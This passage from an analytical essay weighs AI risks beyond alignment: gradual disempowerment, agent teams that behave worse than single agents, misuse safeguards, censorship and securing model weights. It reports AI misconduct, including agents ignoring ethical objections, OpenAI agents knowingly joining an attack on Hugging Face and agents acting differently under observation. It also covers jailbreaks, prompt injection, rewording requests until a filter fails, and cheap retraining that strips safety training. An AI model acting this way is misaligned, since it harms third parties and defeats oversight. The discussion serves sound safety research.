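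Aligned AI systems could also warn people about what was happening, but a warning wouldn't change what each manager gains by automating. A manager might accept that widespread automation will cost people their influence and still automate, because otherwise the firm would go bankrupt and people would lose their influence anyway. To avoid this outcome, the managers need a way to bind all of them at once.

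*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment might interrupt it by provoking strikes, bans or a change of government while people still had the power to act. In that case politics would prevent the disaster, so the criticism does not support the idea that alignment alone would be enough.

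The proposed remedies are also mostly political. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They suggest limits on AI's role in critical decisions, taxes on the revenue it generates, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also call for research on aligning whole societies of people and machines, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their argument draws on economic theory and historical comparisons, so it explains how the process could work but does not establish how likely it is.

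### Well-behaved agents produce bad results together

Experiments on a smaller scale provide evidence for another route, in which agents that behave well alone behave worse as a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. They measured "alignment" by how well the results followed the developer's published principles for the model's behaviour, which is closer to the wider usage of the term than to Christiano's.

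The experiment had 12 tasks, each with a conflict between business success and ethics. In ten of them, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

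The other two tasks involved creating software. One was a system that recommended news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other was a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, and single agents averaged 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more tasks and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a task about expanding a social media business, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41.

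An AI grader might prefer cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the single agents' 0.72. The gap was in the same direction as in the AI grader's scores, although the raters were crowdworkers rather than specialists in ethics and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately.

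The transcripts suggest two explanations. When a manager agent split up a task, its instructions for each part often left out the ethical limits. An agent asked only for financial projections didn't consider whether the overall plan would hurt anyone. Agents with a broader role did raise objections, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise false articles even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

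Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy organisations with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command. The gap did not depend strongly on team size or chain of command, and the choice of model mattered much more.

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

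These gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher numbers mean teams did worse than single agents. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings but remained in the news task, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. An older Claude model, Sonnet 4, showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent.

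The experiment supports testing teams of agents separately from single agents, because a good score for one agent did not reliably predict a good score for the team. It gives weaker support to the claim that solving alignment would leave this problem open, because the single agents were not perfectly aligned and, in two settings, a better-trained model removed most of the difference. One could reasonably expect still better models to remove the rest, or take the news task as a sign that some of it will persist.

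### Großmann's three claims

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses this experiment to argue more broadly against the idea that alignment can make AI safe. Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, that developers cannot solve it where it is defined, and that solving it would not be enough.

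The first objection to the definition is that human values differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time. AI may even change the values by which people later judge it. For example, if millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may become more willing to let them act independently. Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned just because its actions turned out badly. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, this would not show that the system had gone against anyone's intentions at the time.

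These are good reasons to doubt that "human values" are a single fixed target. They are weaker objections to Christiano's definition, which refers to what a particular operator wants. An operator's wishes may be vague, but a developer can often write down a narrow target in advance, such as a list of actions an agent may take. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

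Großmann draws on results from computer science to argue that alignment is unsolvable. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The question can be answerable in principle for neural networks of fixed size, but checking even simple properties may take an impractical amount of computing. Monitoring a system while it runs also has limits, because some harmful requests look just like harmless ones. Training has to rely on examples or scores that only approximate what people want, which leaves room for reward hacking.

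The mathematical results concern the worst case. They also apply to ordinary software, which engineers cannot verify in general but can often make reliable enough to use. Großmann's evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody can offer a general guarantee that a powerful model will stay aligned in every situation, which is narrower than the title suggests. The lack of a guarantee still matters when a system runs at great scale. An agent that failed once in a million tasks and performed 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

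The claim that alignment is insufficient has the best support, although the evidence varies in quality. One example is software that predicts where crime will occur. If it sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the software then sends still more police. Großmann cites research showing that this loop can keep escalating even when the police accurately record the crime they encounter. The software does what it was built to do, but its actions distort the data it learns from. This would probably count as a failure of competence rather than of alignment on Christiano's tree.

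Großmann also cites experiments on groups. In one, agents that conformed to their neighbours could push a population towards the opposite of each agent's default opinion. In another, changing the order in which agents spoke changed the group's decision. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore show that current safety training doesn't carry over reliably from an agent to a group, but not what would happen with perfect alignment.

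Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task but took part anyway, and one gave as a reason "task impossible, peers doing it". The group made things worse, but each agent that knowingly joined in was already misaligned. Better alignment of the individual agents might have stopped this attack, but it would not stop the kind of drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where each system stays within its instructions.

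### Could aligned AI solve the rest?

Aligned AI might be extremely good at solving the problems that alignment leaves open, an objection MacAskill and Moorhouse raise to their own view. Suppose developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If it is badly misaligned, it takes over and no other problem matters. Otherwise, people can ask it to design treaties, strengthen defences and share out wealth. So, the argument goes, alignment is the only problem that needs work today.

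MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for AI to help solve them. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, extra human effort on drug discovery today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They think nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, can mostly wait for the same reason, although a few people should build up expertise. Other problems can't wait, because they arise before AI can help with them or because the chance to solve them disappears.

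| Problem | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | Later AI would make the early work unimportant |
| Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping people's preferences | Mostly | These will probably arrive late |
| A small group seizing power | No | It could happen with less capable AI, and the group would then control the superintelligence |
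| AI that damages public reasoning | No | It may arrive before AI that can manage it |
| Agreements to share power and benefits | No | The winner of a race has little reason to agree afterwards |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | Not entirely | States are already setting precedents that may last for decades |

The most serious case for the objection is a seizure of power by people using AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already hold some power. After a successful coup, citizens could not get the superintelligence to restore the old balance of power, because it would obey the people who had seized control. Better alignment with those people would only make their position more secure.

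Agreements between rivals depend on uncertainty about who will win. Before a race ends, each side may prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign such a treaty, even if an aligned superintelligence could draft an excellent one.

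Institutions also work slowly. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. Political terms last for years, so today's elections and appointments may determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives. Good AI advice also won't help officials who can't get it or won't accept it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants in sensitive posts cannot easily use the best AI models, and that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. Work today on procurement rules, training and trustworthy systems could help governments benefit from AI advice sooner.

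A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A paper from the research organisation Forethought gives the example of merging all advanced AI development into a single project. This would reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give more power to whoever ran the project.

In their argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates technological progress. They consider this more likely than not this century. If progress is slower, institutions will have more time to adapt but will also wait longer for an aligned superintelligence to help them. The order of events matters more than the speed. If reliable AI advice became widely available before anyone could use AI to seize power or mislead the public on a large scale, people could leave much more to AI, but nobody knows whether events will happen in that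 order.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Even if alignment were by far the largest problem, solving it could still leave a lot of risk, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over some period misalignment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the four other problems has a 5% chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a catastrophe from one doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe from another.

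The world avoids catastrophe only if it escapes all five risks. The chance of that is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 57%, so the total risk is about 43%. If researchers removed one of the risks other than misalignment and nothing else changed, the total would fall only to about 40%. If they removed the risk from misalignment instead, it would fall to about 19%. On these numbers alignment deserves the most attention, but solving it would leave that 19% risk from the other four sources.

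In practice, the risks are unlikely to be independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success with one challenge to go along with success with others, because a society that reasons well will handle many of them better. A race between developers could instead raise every risk at once.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race. With a race, the risk from misalignment is 50% and the risk from each of the others is 9%. Without one, those risks are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 30% and 5%, but the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same possible futures, so fewer futures contain at least one. At the opposite extreme, no two catastrophes can occur together, which spreads them over as many futures as possible.

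| How the risks are related | Total risk | After removing misalignment | After removing one other risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43% | 19% | 40% |
| All higher in a race | 40% | 18% | 37% |
| Never occur together | 50% | 20% | 45% |

The totals change only moderately, but correlation makes preventing the race an attractive new option. If governments could do this, the total risk would fall to about 14%. With these numbers, preventing the race reduces the total risk more than solving alignment while the race continues, even though it eliminates none of the five risks. Different numbers could reverse the order.

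The table also assumes that solving alignment leaves the other four risks unchanged, which is what the two sides dispute. If aligned AI helped people reduce each of those risks from 5% to 2%, the total remaining risk in the independent case would be about 8% instead of 19%. If obedient AI instead raised one of them from 5% to 15%, for example by helping a small group seize power, the total would be about 27%.

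## Does better alignment make misuse easier?

A model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to hurt someone. If the fictional company's security agent often ignored instructions or reported flaws that did not exist, it would be little use to the hospital or the criminal. Training it to follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful to both.

Better alignment in Christiano's sense might therefore make misuse worse. But developers do not usually train a model to obey its user in everything, and they add other safeguards. Whether better alignment makes misuse worse depends on whose wishes the model follows when people disagree, and on how well those safeguards work.

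### Google DeepMind's defence against misuse

Shah and colleagues propose making it difficult or unattractive for people with bad intentions to access a model's dangerous capabilities. The developer first checks whether the model has any, since safeguards cost money, slow development and get in the way of honest users. Researchers work out how an attacker could plausibly cause severe harm, and set a threshold of ability at which the model would make this much easier. They then choose tests that indicate how close the model is to the threshold, including multiple-choice questions and trials that compare how well people do a difficult job with and without the model.

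Such tests can underestimate the danger. A developer cannot ethically let an amateur try to build a weapon, so it has to test a safer substitute. A model may also perform better when someone else uses it. Researchers raised performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools. Testers should therefore try about as hard as a motivated attacker would, though nobody has settled how hard that is. The developer needs safeguards if the model succeeds, but if it still fails, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm.

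One safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, or pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better. The training also has to teach the model to tell harmful requests from innocent ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Shah and colleagues cite research which found that this training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Users also keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get around it. Developers can search for jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but the history of image-recognition systems is discouraging. After a decade and more than 9,000 papers, anyone with full access to those systems can still fool them easily.

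The next layer is monitoring. A small program that takes little compute can check every request and pass doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. Monitoring a customer's whole history instead of single requests catches more misuse but intrudes further on privacy. When the monitor detects misuse, the developer can end the conversation or let a weaker model answer.

The developer can also restrict access to people it has vetted. Shah and colleagues model this on banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for unusual transactions. An AI company could ask for identity documents and a statement of intended use, then check whether later requests match that statement. Vetting everybody would be slow, so the company might require vetting only for requests about dangerous subjects.

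Finally, a "red team" tries to break through all these safeguards. A real attacker may put in much more effort than the team, so the developer gives the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Nearly every safeguard against misuse also hinders some legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest judging a safeguard by two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more the safeguard reduces misuse than legitimate use. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a result above 1 favours the safeguard.

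Suppose honest customers gain £100 million a year from the security agent and criminals use it to do £20 million of harm. The Value Ratio is 0.2. The company considers two filters, each of which stops 80% of the harm.

| | Precise filter | Crude filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | £16 million (80%) | £16 million (80%) |
| Legitimate value lost | £5 million (5%) | £20 million (20%) |
| Targetedness Ratio | 16 | 4 |
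| Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The precise filter is worth having, and the crude one does more harm than good. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the filter and any loss of privacy. It is also unreliable when most of the expected harm comes from a rare catastrophe, because the Value Ratio then depends on a probability that nobody knows.

Restrictions on what a model can do, or on who can use it, tend to be badly targeted because they apply long before any harm occurs. A developer often can't tell whether someone asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security professional. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer to limit the damage or punish the offender, as the law does with most crimes. They make exceptions where those later measures work poorly, where the possible harm is very large, or where a restriction barely affects honest users.

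Two of their cases show the difference. Drug-discovery software can also design poisons, and it is hard to protect a population from a chemical attack once someone has the weapon. A developer could block the most toxic results and let researchers who need them apply for approval. Blocking is less suited to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, because the message may look just like a marketing email. Keeping records and investigating customers who repeatedly produce suspicious text would disturb fewer honest users.

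### One model with two levels of safeguards

A developer can target safeguards better by giving customers different levels of access instead of applying one rule to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

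At launch, Anthropic had a verification programme for the life sciences and planned to relax the cyber safeguards through a similar one. Anthropic's later page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, announces a successor for vetted organisations and invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber functions on several models. Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that looks for flaws in computer code and suggests repairs for a person to review.

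Safeguards against misuse still inconvenience some honest users. Fable 5, the previous version, handed higher-risk requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Verdict, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and might block some harmless requests. The Targetedness Ratio can't be calculated from that figure, because it doesn't include how many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a model with weaker cyber skills, because the company wanted a wider safety margin.

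The system card also contains tentative evidence that a model can get better at obeying constraints while getting worse at resisting misuse. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users' unverifiable claims that they were authorised. These results cannot establish that the first change caused the second.

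### The argument for a trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the two do pull against each other. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all mental abilities. The argument begins as a dilemma and can be set out in five premises:

1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
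2. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend would probably try to do so.
3. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people it is aligned with.
4. Some of those people would use it to dominate or gravely harm everyone else.
5. They could not carry out such a plan with an AGI that did not follow their wishes.

The first two premises imply that misaligned AGI could lead to an AI takeover. The other premises imply that aligned AGI could lead to a catastrophe caused by people, and that alignment makes this catastrophe possible.

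The second premise rests on the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. A critic can reply that a moderate amount of power is usually enough, or that an AGI might act on a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal relentlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior system might lose very little by seizing power. They also expect AGI to be able to plan, and so to notice when power would help. They call this argument credible but not established.

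They do not think the other half of the dilemma follows logically. Whether the third and fourth premises lead to disaster depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. If it gives weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally, nobody is left outside the group for its members to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AGI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a tyrant's long plan. In the worst case, a partly aligned AGI might help with a single catastrophic act and still be liable to take over.

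The answer also depends on whether the AGI keeps up with changes in what people want. In "static" alignment, the AGI's goals match people's current goals, while "dynamic" alignment maintains the match when people change their minds. Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone with a complicated plan, because the AGI will follow each new instruction. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but the AGI can become misaligned when people's goals change.

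Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore replace the dilemma with the claim that some influential current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The size of the increase depends on who can use the techniques.

| Technique | What it does | How it could increase misuse | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on people's or another AI's judgements of its answers | Makes it more helpful and accurate for a user with bad aims, and lets a designer train in bad aims | Users, if they get past its refusals; designers; customers allowed to retrain it |
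| Representation engineering | Changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity | Gives precise control over traits such as honesty | Designers, and anyone else with the weights |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from people | Lets people redirect it towards harmful goals | Whoever can issue the corrections |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route, though it could make badly chosen goals harder to change | |

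One weakness in the argument about users is that the same feedback that makes a model helpful also teaches it to refuse harmful requests, so the net effect on misuse could go either way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse. Their reply is plausible for a long project that needs dependable assistance, but less convincing where a single piece of information would be enough.

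Refusal training offers little protection against misuse by a model's designers, because they can retrain the model. A government or a criminal might also force them to do so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that alignment techniques may still be worth using even if they inevitably increase the risk of misuse, depending on how much they raise that risk and how much they reduce the risk from misalignment. They favour work on robustness and on "AI control", which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. They also propose research on preventing a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control of a model's behaviour. They say that safety tests should cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by customers, and that papers on alignment should assess how people might abuse the methods.

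They emphasise governance because many social measures reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Slowing a race between developers, for example, leaves more time to check for misalignment and to build defences against misuse. Independent risk assessments and clear liability could also reduce both risks. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It lets more people misuse the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

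### Alignment methods in the hands of censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make a related case about existing systems. They argue that the methods for stopping a model from giving bomb-making instructions work equally well for stopping it from discussing a massacre. Because people disagree about where free speech should end, the paper concentrates on clear cases. It counts control of a model's answers as misuse if the control violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it.

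A censor can intervene at three stages. The first is before training, when developers filter the text the model will learn from and can remove political facts along with spam and pornography. Chinese companies reportedly filter out material that conflicts with "core socialist values". Censorship can also affect models made elsewhere, because developers in other countries train on Chinese text that censors have already shaped. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, though their developers may never have intended this.

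The next opportunity is the training that teaches a model how to respond. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline to answer. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Shah and colleagues recommend the same kind of refusal training, but for different subjects.

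The last stage is the running model, where changes are quick and easy but superficial. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Private owners can intervene too. After Elon Musk publicly objected to some answers from his company's model Grok, its tone shifted, apparently because of changes to its standing instructions. One instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and some of the updates also led Grok to praise Hitler.

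These cases, in which the user is the victim, fall outside Google DeepMind's definition of misuse because the developer, or the state that regulates it, wants the result.

There is good evidence that censors use these methods, but it doesn't establish how much alignment research has added to censors' power. Governments controlled search engines and newspapers long before chatbots existed, and they can ban a foreign model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann raise themselves. Better methods probably improve the quality of censorship. A crude filter blocks a whole topic, but a well-trained model can discuss it fluently from the approved point of view, and readers may not notice.

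Some people conclude that alignment research should stop, or at least that jailbreaks should remain possible so that users can get around censorship, as people in repressive countries do with private networks. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because unsafe models also hurt people and help criminals, and because the potential harm will grow as systems become more autonomous. They propose independent audits, public tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and competition among many models. Competition helps only people who are free to choose another model, and public tests are especially important where the state is the censor, because it will not order an audit of its own censorship.

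### Whose wishes should the model follow?

The most direct reply to the trade-off is to align the model with something other than the user, such as its developer's rules. If those rules forbid helping with cyber attacks, a criminal's request for such help conflicts with the model's alignment. On this view, a better-aligned model would be harder for customers to misuse because it would refuse more reliably, and jailbreaks would count as failures of alignment.

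A well-behaved model can still be deceived. A criminal who poses as a security consultant asks for something the rules allow, and the model may have no way to check the story. Because the model lacks information about who is asking, vetting customers would help more than training the model further to obey.

The developer's rules also don't protect against misuse by the developer. Ethical principles could, if the model followed them even when that meant refusing its developer. Anthropic trains its models towards a published constitution that describes their intended values. But a company can rewrite such a document, and Ball and Hackemann point out that training from written guidelines makes a model's values easier to change, whether for better or worse.

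To remove that danger, a developer would have to build a model that resisted attempts to change its principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that stable goals may make some forms of misuse harder but are also a risk factor for an AI takeover. If the developer had made a mistake in the principles, nobody could easily correct it. Whether to build such a model depends on whether it seems more likely that the people in control will abuse their power or that the model's values will turn out to be wrong. A compromise is to keep the model correctable but require several independent parties to approve a change.

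### How much has AI helped people do harm?

Researchers could measure how alignment affects misuse by having people attempt the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task using versions of a model from before and after it was trained to be helpful. Most of the available evidence concerns the simpler question of whether AI helps people with dangerous work at all.

In biology, early results suggested that access to language models had little effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a language model produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Laboratory work also demands practical skill, which these studies did not test. In a randomised trial reported in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core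 sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages are roughly four people and five. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI enabled many beginners to do the whole job, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is a company's assessment of its own model, not a laboratory result, but the model is much more recent than those in the trial.

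Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that most publicly known cases of misuse involved manipulating information, for instance by faking images of political candidates or impersonating people in scam calls. More serious cases have occurred in cybersecurity, including the largely automated attacks of 2025 that Casper and colleagues describe, in which the attackers used one of Anthropic's models. The kind of reliability that honest customers pay for also helped these attackers, because the commercial model followed their instructions well enough to do much of the work. They did not need to steal a model's weights or build a model of their own.

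## What has to be secured, and against whom?

The attackers of 2025 used a commercial service, so Anthropic could watch what they did and cut them off. No supplier could do this to someone who had stolen the model's weights. An adversary can also do harm without stealing the weights, by altering the training data, breaking into the computers the model runs on, or turning an agent against outside systems.

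| What needs protection | What an adversary could do | Who might try |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model unsupervised and strip out its safeguards | A foreign intelligence service, an employee, or the model copying itself |
| Training data and process | Plant behaviour that the developer does not know about | An employee, an outsider whose text the developer collects, or a model that helps to train its successor |
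| Computers the model runs on | Read customers' data or switch off monitoring | Criminals, an employee or the model |
| Outside systems an agent can reach | Steal or destroy what belongs to other people | A hostile user or the model |

These adversaries start with different levels of access. An outside thief has to get in, while an employee already has a password and a reason to be there. A hostile user is a customer whom the company invites to send requests, and the model already runs on the company's machines. A firewall that keeps out the thief won't stop an employee, and background checks offer no protection against the model.

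An agent may also face an adversary that neither its developer nor its user knows about. A web page or email that the agent reads may contain instructions that someone put there to take control of it, which is called prompt injection. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which tools for detecting such instructions performed near chance against attacks that manipulated the agent's context.

Older schemes have no clear place for a model that acts as an adversary. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, repeats one from 2021 in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). The scheme divides AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as discrimination and user error, and intentional ones, such as stolen models, and it lists "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional. That label fits an agent that misreads its permissions, but not the OpenAI agents that knowingly joined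 the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Großmann also cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed.

### Why averages mislead

Ordinary safety engineering mostly deals with dangers that do not respond to the defence. For wind on a bridge, engineers can estimate how strong the gusts will be and add a margin. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the weakest bolt and can come back after a failed attempt.

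Suppose the fictional company's filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests. This protects well against honest customers who make one by accident, because only one such request in a thousand gets an answer. But an attacker can send a thousand differently worded versions of the same request. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, and the filter may never stop it.

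Averaging across several defences is just as misleading. If the company keeps copies of the weights in four places and guards three of them very well, a thief will go to the fourth.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 300 works and finds that defences designed for a fixed set of attacks often do worse when attackers adapt. It recommends testing high-risk systems before release, both against attackers who know everything about the model and against attackers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It also recommends that, after release, developers track how often attacks succeed and have a procedure for repairing weaknesses.

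The worst case also matters more here than for accidents. Honest users might never type a harmful request that gets past a filter, but an attacker has a reason to search for one. An imperfect defence can still be useful. For example, a safe that takes ten hours to open is good enough if a guard checks it every hour.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

Since no defence stops everyone, one can rate a company's security by the strongest adversary it would probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels on this basis and identifies 38 ways to attack a developer.

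| Level | Adversary it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
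| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND team thought that a company would probably need government help to reach the fifth level. The levels concern theft of weights, so even at a company with a high rating, someone could have tampered with the training data. The figures for people and money may also be out of date, because AI agents that find software flaws could let a small team do work that once needed a large one.

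Companies' current security is harder to assess. Anthropic said that the security measures it introduced in May 2025 mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. That corresponds roughly to RAND's third level, but the description is Anthropic's own and more than a year old. Outsiders cannot easily check such descriptions, partly because publishing the details would help attackers.

After the US elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies. If so, it might have fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. Wiblin wants Congress to make companies fix this before they train more powerful models, and to obtain the full story of an incident in which, he says, a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. His suspicion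 about China does not identify a particular theft, and neither it nor Anthropic's statement is enough to place a company on RAND's scale today.

### What a thief can undo

A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model, and a little retraining can remove much of its safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects evidence of this. One team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. Another team needed only about a hundred examples. Retraining can weaken safety even when the examples are harmless, so a customer might weaken a model's safety by accident.

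These experiments used older models, but newer work suggests the same conclusion. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Dev and colleagues, who found it much easier to remove safety training from models with published weights than to improve their underlying abilities in biology. The danger of a stolen model therefore depends heavily on what it could already do. Removing the safeguards from a weak model still leaves the thief with a weak model, but stealing a frontier model provides abilities that would be very expensive to create.

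Safety training is easy to remove because it often suppresses a model's dangerous abilities without deleting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes such training as a "wrapper" around what the model can already do.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In work described in the same review, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted harmful retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about biological threats. This is good evidence that filtering can make a model harder to misuse after theft. But frontier models are probably much larger, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that researchers do not know which abilities the method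 works for. Filtering would also suit the fictional company poorly, because its honest customers pay for the same skill that a thief would want.

Someone can retrain a model without stealing its weights. Some developers let customers retrain a model on the developer's computers, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. The developer can still close that customer's account, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public or a thief has spread copies.

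Weight theft may matter less than it seems if similar models soon become public. The Singapore Consensus puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, only several months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, stealing a closed model's weights gives criminals a lead of months. That could still be long enough to attack hospitals that have not yet fixed security flaws in their software, and a state might gain much more by learning how a rival builds its models. The small gap is also a reason to strengthen society's defences, since protecting the weights can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

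Developers should therefore also test what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm. The Singapore Consensus calls for such tests of open-weight models and notes that they are uncommon. Closed models need them too if someone could plausibly steal the weights.

### Tampering and hidden loyalties

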